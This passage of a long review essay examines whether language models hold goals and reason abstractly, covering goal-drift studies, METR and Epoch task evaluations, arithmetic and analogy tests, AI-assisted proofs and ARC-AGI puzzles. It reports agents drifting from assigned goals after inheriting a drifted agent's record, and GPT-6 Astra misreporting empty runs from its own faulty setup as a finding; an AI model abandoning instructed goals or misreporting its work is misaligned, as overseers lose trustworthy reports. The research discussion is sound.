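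Another probe was used to test whether the model's planned moves could be decoded from its internal activity. It identified the next move 41.5% of the time from activity before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time from activity afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. From activity before the reasoning, it also recovered all of the next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, it decoded the next few moves more accurately but longer plans less accurately.

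Stronger evidence that the agent uses its internal map would come from changing the goal on that map and seeing the agent walk to the wrong place. The researchers tried this by copying in the network's activity from a grid on which the goal or the agent had moved. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map did not change the agent's choices. Its choices changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. Altering every layer where the model reads the grid is much like giving it a different grid. The probes therefore show that the model contains information about its goal and its coming moves, but we don't yet know whether the agent uses this information in the form the probes found.

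### Drift, and errors with no goal behind them

Crossing a grid takes a few dozen steps at most, but an agent has to keep a high-level goal for much longer. *Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its original instruction. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested for it over more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The researchers exposed agents to competing goals, or had them pursue a different goal for a while as a means to the original one. Every agent drifted more when it had to adapt over a long period under pressure to change course.

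Newer agents resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents ran a hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation with instructions to maximise its profits, and recent models kept to the goal under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers started these models off with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the models often continued in the same direction.

The instruction was the same in both cases, so how closely the agents followed it depended partly on the rest of their input. This is what we would expect from Shanahan's account of a model playing a character. The record showed a fund manager who cared about something other than profit, and the model continued as that manager. A human taking over the fund might also assume that the last manager had good reasons, but we would expect someone with a firm goal to check the instructions at some point.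 The finding matters in practice because long projects often pass from one agent to another through stored notes.

Drift suggests that something has replaced the original goal. An agent can also go wrong without pursuing anything else. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates these possibilities with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that is the same every time, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The share of the error that comes from variance is the *error-incoherence*. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 100 and its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same error, but it is right on average, so all of the error is variance and its incoherence is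 1. A model that alternates between 100 and 120 has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 100, so its incoherence is 0.5.

An AI system that consistently pursued the wrong objective would make errors of bias. Errors of variance are more like industrial accidents. The paper tests a theory that more intelligent systems are less coherent and harder to describe in terms of a single goal. In an artificial environment built for the purpose, variance's share of the error rose as the models grew, until it was nearly all of the error.

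If this holds for large agents in general, it counts against the idea that their mistakes come from hidden goals. It doesn't show that they lack goals, because the measure covers only errors, and an agent may pursue its goal steadily whenever it succeeds. The result also depends on what the researcher counts as an answer. For example, a model might make the same mistake on every run by measuring each block only once. Because the measurement errors differ between runs, it will build different bad towers, and its mistakes will look random to a researcher who compares only the towers.

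### Longer tasks and newer models

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task agents can finish. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a large collection. They then fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures and find the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is its 50% time horizon. The curve has roughly this form:

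P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance that an agent finishes a task that takes a person t hours, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and β equal to 1, an agent would finish 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour ones. All of these hours, including the horizon, refer to how long a person would take, and the agent may need far less time.

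In early 2026 the best measured horizon rose from about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to about 12, for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the second figure a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the collection contained few tasks long enough to make the model fail, and METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. By November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

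*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurement, from 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

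The trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human completion times and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

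A bigger dispute is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared a projection of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projection gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam's comparison implies horizons of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine at Google. The projection relies on a general index of AI capability, and Naam acknowledges objections that the index may be a poor fit and that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to attribute to measurement error alone. The two kinds of task differ in how clearly their goals are stated, and METR's mostly come with a definite test of success.

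Where no such test exists, the agent has to judge whether its own work is good enough. Epoch AI, a research group, tried this with tasks from its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for a human employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. The agent completed the steps of the experiment but missed its purpose, and reported the empty runs as a major finding about those models.

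The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with six models. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capability. A failing score could again mean either that a model lacks an ability or that it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt's method could help show which, for example by giving GPT-6 Astra the flawed experiment and asking it only to check the set-up. If it then noticed that the other models had too little room to answer, it had the ability but failed to use it during the larger task.

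METR noticed similar problems with Mythos 5. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. These failures have more to do with understanding a goal than with persisting in it.

### What a test of self-set goals would need

Nearly all of these experiments measure prompted goals. Everitt and colleagues say theirs covers only these, and METR and Epoch also score agents on assignments people gave them. The useless key, the inherited drift and probably the single measurements show trained tendencies interfering with a prompted goal. The training objective plays no direct part once training is over. None of the experiments tests for self-set aims in the strong sense, so they can't confirm or refute the sceptics' premise that language models have no goals of their own.

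Everitt's formula could be extended to such aims, because its return can be anything a researcher can count. In the grid without a door, for example, a researcher could count keys instead of arrivals at the goal and calculate how directed the agent is towards keys. It is hard to know what to count, because anyone who searches a record of behaviour long enough will find a goal that fits it. For a fair test, a researcher would identify the suspected goal from one set of sessions and then use it to predict what the agent does in new ones.

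The new sessions would have to give the agent spare time and resources, and no instruction that favours the suspected goal. If the agent has the goal, it should find another route when the researchers block the usual one, and it should give up something for it, such as part of its score on an assigned task. The goal should also persist when the researchers reword the prompt or restart the agent without its stored notes. Otherwise the agent may be playing a character that the prompt suggested.

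Even then, the researchers would have to rule out training as the source. They would need to know what the developers rewarded and, ideally, compare versions of the same model with and without a particular kind of reward. Outside researchers can rarely do this with the leading models. Everything a model does also depends on its training in some way, just as human aims depend on genes and upbringing. If any influence from training disqualified a goal, no model could pass, and by the same standard no person could either. A usable test has to allow aims that grew out of training but were not directly rewarded, and sceptics would need to say how far removed from the reward an aim must be to count as the model's own.

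## Whether language models reason abstractly or match patterns

A model can solve new problems by learning the rule behind them or by learning a cue that usually accompanies the rule. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) found that models tended to turn the word "discount" into a multiplication whatever the context. This works on most school questions about discounts, because they require multiplication, but it fails when the shop has already taken the discount off the price.

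Sceptics build their case about abstract reasoning on examples like this:

1. Pretraining exploits any regularity in text that helps to predict what comes next.
2. Problems and their solutions share many surface regularities, such as tell-tale words and familiar sequences of steps.
3. A model can therefore give right answers without holding the rule.
4. When researchers change the surface of a problem and keep its rule, models do worse.
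5. So the models were matching patterns, and they do not reason abstractly.

Steps 1 to 3 seem right, and they also apply to students taking an exam. A high score alone can't show that a model knows the rule. Step 5 has a weakness, because a solver who knows the rule may still fail the changed problem for another reason, such as an arithmetic mistake.

The conclusion is also ambiguous. It may mean that models cannot abstract, that they abstract unreliably, or that they abstract using features a person would not have picked. The argument supports expecting a long wait for general AI only if models cannot abstract, or do so too unreliably for it to make a practical difference.

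### A new surface for an old rule

The standard test changes how a problem looks but keeps its structure. Letter strings are a clear example, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has worked with them since the 1980s. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. A model may answer i j k m for the same reason, or because its training text contains many alphabetical sequences and puzzles like this one.

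Now suppose the alphabet has a new order, beginning x, l, a, k, w, j, r, t, and the solver can see all of it. If x l a k changes to x l a w, what should a k w j change to? The rule is the same as before, because w follows k in the new order. The letter after j is r, so the answer is a k w r. A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will put k after j and answer a k w k, so the mistake shows which alphabet the solver used.

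But shuffling the alphabet also adds work. Solvers already know what follows l in the ordinary alphabet, whereas in the shuffled one they must find each letter in a row of 26 and read off its neighbour. Accuracy could drop because the solver never had the rule or because it lost its place in the row. Most disputes over changed-surface tests are about this kind of added difficulty.

### School arithmetic and the small kiwis

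GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of these questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. All versions of a question require the same reasoning, so a child who can solve one should be able to solve the others.

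The models' scores varied more than that. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range for the rewritten ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought that some original questions might have leaked into the training data. Changing the names in the questions affected scores less than changing the numbers.

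Mirzadeh and colleagues' most famous result came from adding an irrelevant clause to each question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this cut accuracy by up to 65%, and even the strongest models became less accurate. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause mostly didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models were copying the kinds of steps they had seen in training, where the answer usually depends on every number in the question.

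The evidence from the rewritten questions has since turned out to be weak. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and fitted this equation to each one's answers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × variant + u

Here p is the chance of a right answer, a is the model's general level, and variant is 0 for an original question and 1 for a rewritten one. The term u is the difficulty of the underlying question, included so that 50 versions of one hard question do not count as 50 independent failures. If b is below zero, the model does worse on rewritten questions. For example, if b were −0.5, a model that answered an original question correctly 90% of the time would answer the rewritten ones correctly about 85% of the time. Only eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant change.

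Długosz and colleagues also found that the rewritten questions contained larger numbers, a difference Mirzadeh and colleagues had believed was not significant. Allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight remaining models. One of the eight, Microsoft's phi-2, no longer showed the effect when it could write its solution as a short program and have a computer do the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably with calculation. The researchers found an explanation other than patterns learned in training for all but two models.

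Twelve non-significant results do not prove that the effect is zero, especially with only 100 underlying questions. The re-analysis also left out the irrelevant clauses and covered only open models with fewer than 30 billion weights, so it does not explain why models subtracted the small kiwis. They may have done so partly because the clause invites a misreading. Teachers rarely include such a detail for no reason, and some children would probably subtract the small kiwis too, though Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test any children.

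Newer models are much harder to distract. *DERELAB* (2026) gives a model a series of updates, some relevant to the question and some not, and measures how often an irrelevant one makes it wrongly change its answer. On the easier problems, this happened 36.2% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and 15.2% with the 70-billion-weight version, but only 0.9% with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 0.3% with Google's Gemma-4-31B, which is small enough to download. Irrelevant updates also moved Llama-3.1-8B's confidence more than relevant ones did, while GPT-5.1 reacted about 1.3 times as strongly to the relevant ones. The benchmark uses logic problems rather than arithmetic ones like the kiwi problem, but it tests the same weakness. Since that weakness almost disappeared within two years, it was probably never inherent in the design of language models.

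### The dispute over analogies

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu started a second argument in 2023 with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3 and university students several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings. GPT-3, which had not been trained specifically to solve analogies, matched or beat the students on most of them.

Martha Lewis and Mitchell replied in 2024 with *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which used shuffled alphabets like the one above. Between two and 20 letters were out of their usual places, and some versions replaced the letters with unfamiliar symbols. People did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse, as one would expect of systems that rely on the familiar alphabet. Anticipating the complaint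 about extra work, Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models to name the next letter in the shuffled order, which they could mostly do.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied within months that solving the shuffled problems requires keeping track of positions in a long list, and that language models of the time were known to be bad at counting. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, it performed about as well as people.

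Each side was right about a different claim. A program that finds a letter's position in a list and returns the next item is the successor rule, in a form that works for any alphabet. A model that can write this program has the rule, which is enough to refute the view that it cannot abstract. But Lewis and Mitchell did find a real weakness. The people in their study applied the rule to an unfamiliar alphabet without extra tools, whereas GPT-4 could name a successor when asked but often failed to use it in an analogy. This is a failure of reliability, and it matters less in practice now because GPT-4 is long out of date and current agents can normally run code.

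### Puzzles that were too long, or impossible

In June 2025 another group at Apple, again including Mirzadeh, published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take seven moves and ten take 1,023.

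On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds failed completely. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, even though they had not reached their output limit. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the researchers gave them the algorithm and asked them only to follow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in that puzzle, yet it made a mistake after a handful of moves in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The researchers suspected that long river-crossing puzzles were rare in the training text, which would suggest that the model relied on memorized examples rather than a general method.

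Within days, Alex Lawsen published a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with the help of Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that the river crossings with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three were impossible, yet the Apple test had marked the models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also objected that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limit. Models that could not list every move for 15 discs could still write a short program that produced the list.

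The complaint about length holds for the tallest towers, but it does not explain failures at eight or ten discs. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, ten discs need roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000, while fifteen need over 300,000. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Spanish researchers, repeated the tests and found that the models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages. But they could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, although this puzzle had seemed to be the clearest evidence of memorisation.

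The models still have difficulty carrying out long procedures exactly. A solver who gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake. Few people would manage it by hand either, and we wouldn't conclude that they didn't understand the puzzle. The decline in the amount of working is harder to excuse because it looks like giving up early, much as agents did in Everitt's tower-building tests when they measured each block only once.

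Output limits still complicate this kind of research. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested whether seven open models could tell if a set of logical conditions could all be true together, with each problem worded in six ways. Phi4-reasoning-plus often ran past the maximum length, and the researchers counted those answers as wrong. Because a model can score highly by answering "yes" nearly every time, the researchers also required each "yes" to include values that satisfied every condition, which a program checked. Such values are hard to produce from surface cues, and mathematical proofs are useful evidence for the same reason.

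### What models say the rule is, and what goes on inside

Researchers can also ask a model to state the rule. Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues did this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles related to the ARC-AGI tests and built around simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". The solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The researchers asked each model for the finished grid and its rule in words, then judged whether the rule captured the idea the puzzle's designer had in mind.

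When the grids came as text, with a number for each colour, the best models produced correct grids about as often as people did, but more of the models' stated rules relied on shortcuts that happened to fit the examples. Suppose that in every example the object to be removed is the innermost one, and its colour also has the highest number. "Remove the object with the highest number" then gives the right grid, although the intended rule is to remove the innermost object. When the grids came as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but many of their stated rules were still the intended ones, which they failed to apply. Judging the models by correct grids alone therefore overrated them on text and underrated them on images.

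A stated rule is imperfect evidence of how a model got its answer, since models, like people, sometimes give explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers. The models in the study are also more than a year old. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have no abstractions at all. A shortcut about colour numbers is still a general rule that applies to new cases, even though it isn't the rule a person would look for.

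Yukang Yang, Webb and colleagues looked inside the networks, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models sequences of made-up syllables that followed a simple pattern, such as "la ti la, bo ku bo, fe mi …", where the answer is "fe". The pattern is A-B-A, and it has nothing to do with the syllables themselves. The researchers traced the work to three groups of attention heads, which are the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another:

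- Heads in the early layers turn each syllable into something like a variable, so that "fe" gets the role of A because of its relation to the syllables around it.
- Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern over these variables, and predict that another A comes next.
- Heads in the late layers look up which syllable currently has the role of A, and produce "fe".

This is nearly a textbook description of reasoning with abstract symbols, and no programmer designed it. The evidence is also causal. When the researchers copied activity in these heads from a sequence with a different pattern, the model's answer changed as the theory predicted, and disabling the heads made the model perform worse. In the grid experiments on goals, by contrast, changing a single layer had no effect on the agent's choices. Patterns like A-B-A are very simple, and we can't tell from this finding how often models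 use such circuits on harder problems, where a shortcut may be easier. But a system with a working mechanism for variables has the capacity for abstraction.

### Mitchell's "alien intelligence"

Mitchell has taken the sceptical side in most of these disputes, but her position in 2026 is more moderate than readers might expect. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that coping with novelty takes something like a world model or a collection of them, that analogy is very much part of this, and that she did not think language models "yet have that kind of capacity". She also said that people are less general than they like to think, and that much of their generality comes from living among others rather than from individual intelligence. She was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body.

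That interview was in March. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reported that she regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and thinks researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She wants them to borrow from psychologists who study babies and animals, which, like AI, cannot reliably explain how they arrived at an answer.

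Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and was usually right. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tried questioners who did not know the answer, the horse failed. Hans had been reading tiny movements that people made when the tapping reached the right number. More sums from questioners who knew the answers would not have revealed this, because Hans would have kept getting them right. Pfungst had to think of another explanation and design a test in which the two explanations predicted different results.

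Researchers testing a machine should therefore treat a high score as something to explain. They should think of rival explanations, vary the materials so that those explanations predict different results, and look closely at the mistakes. Shuffled alphabets and stated rules are both attempts to do this. Sceptics should examine failures just as carefully, and some have not. Other researchers were the ones who found that larger numbers and impossible river crossings could explain failures the sceptics had reported.

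"Alien" describes the system in Beger's study better than "incapable" does, but it leaves open how much an alien form of abstraction can achieve.

### A harder test: open problems in mathematics

A model could in principle pass any school test by matching patterns, because somebody has already written down similar problems. An open problem in mathematics has no known solution to copy, so if pattern matching means retrieving the steps of similar solved problems, it should not be enough to solve one.

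On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. A simple formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x, and the error in that estimate depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros lie on a single line. If they do, the estimate is off by roughly x^(1/2) at most.

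Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a partial result among hundreds of other machine-written papers. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), it confined the zeros to a narrower strip around the line and reduced the possible error to roughly x^(7/8). For the count of primes below 10^24, that is an error of up to about 10^21, which the full hypothesis reduces to about 10^12.

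Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) says this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers, and the next day the two main organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

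*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account of the work, which contains the most interesting evidence about abstraction. Mathematicians have long known a parallel setting, called function fields, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers and the corresponding hypothesis has been proved. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses a function that equals zero many times over at the same points. This repetition has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge combined two ideas from a simplified problem and found the right setting to look for an analogy. Those ideas led to a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates the repetition of a zero, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge says Claude was far ahead near the end.

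That is an analogy in the full sense, because the same structure appears in materials that look nothing alike. The proof was also joint work. Alpöge chose the problem, the starting ideas and the setting, so it is not evidence that Claude would have found the proof alone.

People contributed less to the result on matrix multiplication. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a machine-generated proof in October that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and another on 24 November that nothing lower is possible.

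The argument for the lower limit is by contradiction. If a faster method existed, applying it repeatedly could shrink a certain kind of network, one that checks whether all the words in a list are different, below the minimum size set by a separate theorem. To show that the shrinking works, the proof assigns each part of the calculation a number that behaves like a distance. The critical case is a tripod with three equal arms, from which the ratio 9/4 follows. It is hard to see what finished solution a system could have been copying when it turned a question about multiplication into one about lists of words, and then into geometry, and reached an answer that most experts did not expect.

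AI systems seem to be good at more kinds of mathematics than finding counterexamples. A fast computer can search for those by trying a great many numbers, and a single exception refutes a claim about all numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tested this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of 372 results were counterexamples.

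The choice of problems matters too. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model, and the release contains the 372 on which the model made progress. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A success rate of around one in ten is only weak evidence against the model's ability to abstract, since nobody else had solved the problems, but the model may have succeeded on the ones that happened to suit a machine. djbinder's ranking partly addresses this concern, because it does not depend on what the machine could solve. The Riemann hypothesis addresses it better, because people had chosen that problem *in advance*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, observes in Mowshowitz's article that it was the problem people had most often named as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

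In all of these cases, people or companies decided what was worth proving. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes a group called the Association for Human Mathematics, which complained that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", and has little patience with the complaint. On the question of goals, the complaint confirms that the systems were working on assigned problems, but it has no bearing on whether they reasoned about them abstractly.

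Mathematicians' reactions to AI solutions are useful here because they can recognise where the ideas came from. Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, borrowed from a different field, for replacing one kind of geometric object with another, and had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model probably got the trick from Sauer, but picking a method out of one paper and seeing that it fits two unrelated problems is abstract reasoning. Sauer remarks that human mathematicians also rely on a few tricks. Similarly, the stated contribution of the proof of the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is to make two existing methods compatible.

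Sceptics could make a better case from how hard the Riemann proof is to read. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A person who had grasped why the hypothesis is true could presumably explain it in fewer. But Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively and soon, and matrix multiplication is an encouraging precedent, because OpenAI's proof in October contained an idea that people could extract and use. Within weeks, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof that 9/4 is achievable, other mathematicians had extended the result to more number systems, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*,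 had written an explanation for human readers.

### Incapable, unreliable or different

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that language models do not reason abstractly, is false as it stands. Yang and colleagues gave evidence against it in 2025, when they found circuits that handle variables, and the proofs of 2026 make it untenable. One could redefine "pattern matching" to include helping to find the structure of Stepanov's proof in a setting where nobody had managed to see it, but then most of what mathematicians do would also count as pattern matching, and the term would no longer describe a shortcoming.

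The claim that language models reason unreliably still holds, but more narrowly than its supporters stated it in 2024. Irrelevant details still mislead small and older models, though the best models ignore them. The best models still get some easy questions wrong, mostly visual ones, in tests such as Humanity's First Exam. They also do best where their errors can be caught, which is unusually easy in mathematics. A proof of 17 million lines would be worthless if one line in a thousand were wrong, but Lean rejects a faulty line and the model can try again. The models in the Tower of Hanoi test had no such check. Yann LeCun's exception for mathematics and programming, where reasoning consists largely of manipulating symbols, therefore still has some merit. Success in those fields does not guarantee success with pictures, physical objects or research whose results no program can check.

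The best-supported claim is that language models reason differently from people. The models in Beger's study found rules that worked but that people would not have chosen, and Claude proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics in a form that nobody can read. Experience with people is therefore a poor guide to when a model will fail. A model that can prove a hard theorem still has to be tested on whether it can count kiwis, which we could take for granted in a person.

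The fact that language models reason differently from people is weak evidence that general intelligence is far off. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a system that succeeds by unfamiliar methods scores as high as one that succeeds by ours, so a sceptic would have to name tasks at which the unfamiliar methods fail. The obvious candidates are tasks where nobody states the problem, the rules are new, and the system has to work out for itself what would count as success.

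## Puzzles and games that must be worked out without instructions

François Chollet has designed a series of tests that don't state the rules of a problem or, in the latest version, its aim. The tests are based on his definition of intelligence as efficiency in gaining new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. A program that has played millions of chess games may beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts.

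Slightly simplified, his formula is:

I = average over tasks of [w × D / (P + E)]

D is the difficulty of generalising, or the share of a solution that the training examples don't supply. P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system had at the start. E is experience, the relevant information the system received while learning, including repeats of anything it had failed to absorb. The weight w is how much we value skill at the task. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a card game, with D at 0.5, P at 0.1 and w at 1. One learns from a few hands, so its E is 0.4 and it scores 1. The other needs the same lessons repeated many times, so its E is 4.9 and it scores 0.1.

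Chollet's measure, unlike Legg and Hutter's, penalises an agent for what it knew beforehand. Pretraining on trillions of words therefore counts against a language model if it is relevant to the task, whether we call it prior knowledge or experience. Both measures rely on the lengths of shortest possible programs and cannot be calculated for a real system.

### Grids with a hidden rule

Chollet's practical solution was to give every solver roughly the same P and E. ARC-AGI-1, which he released with the 2019 paper, has the same before-and-after format as the ConceptARC puzzles, on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The examples might show every closed outline filled with yellow and every outline with a gap left empty. The only prior knowledge solvers need is what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object or the difference between inside and outside, and the only experience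 they get is the handful of examples. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules that take several steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds on average for one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the older ones.

AI now scores highly on both tests. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison 2024). In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 came a little later. The best entry in its 2025 contest reached 24%, and this year's winner reached 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has scored 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second, according to *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests.

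The high scores overstate the models' efficiency, because E is no longer the same for everyone. The foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use those numbers for those colours, but the prompt had not mentioned the test or explained the code. The foundation concludes that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. A model trained this way has practised on far more puzzles than the three or four examples on the page.

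### Games with no stated rules

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that random play completes a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on the easy opening levels.

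In the game cd82, the player controls a container that can turn and dip into paint, and has to reproduce a small picture in the corner of the screen. Nobody tells the player any of this. The game calls on all four of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test:

- *Exploration*: trying the keys to see what each one does.
- *Modelling*: working out that one key turns the container, another dips it, and the angle determines which side gets the paint.
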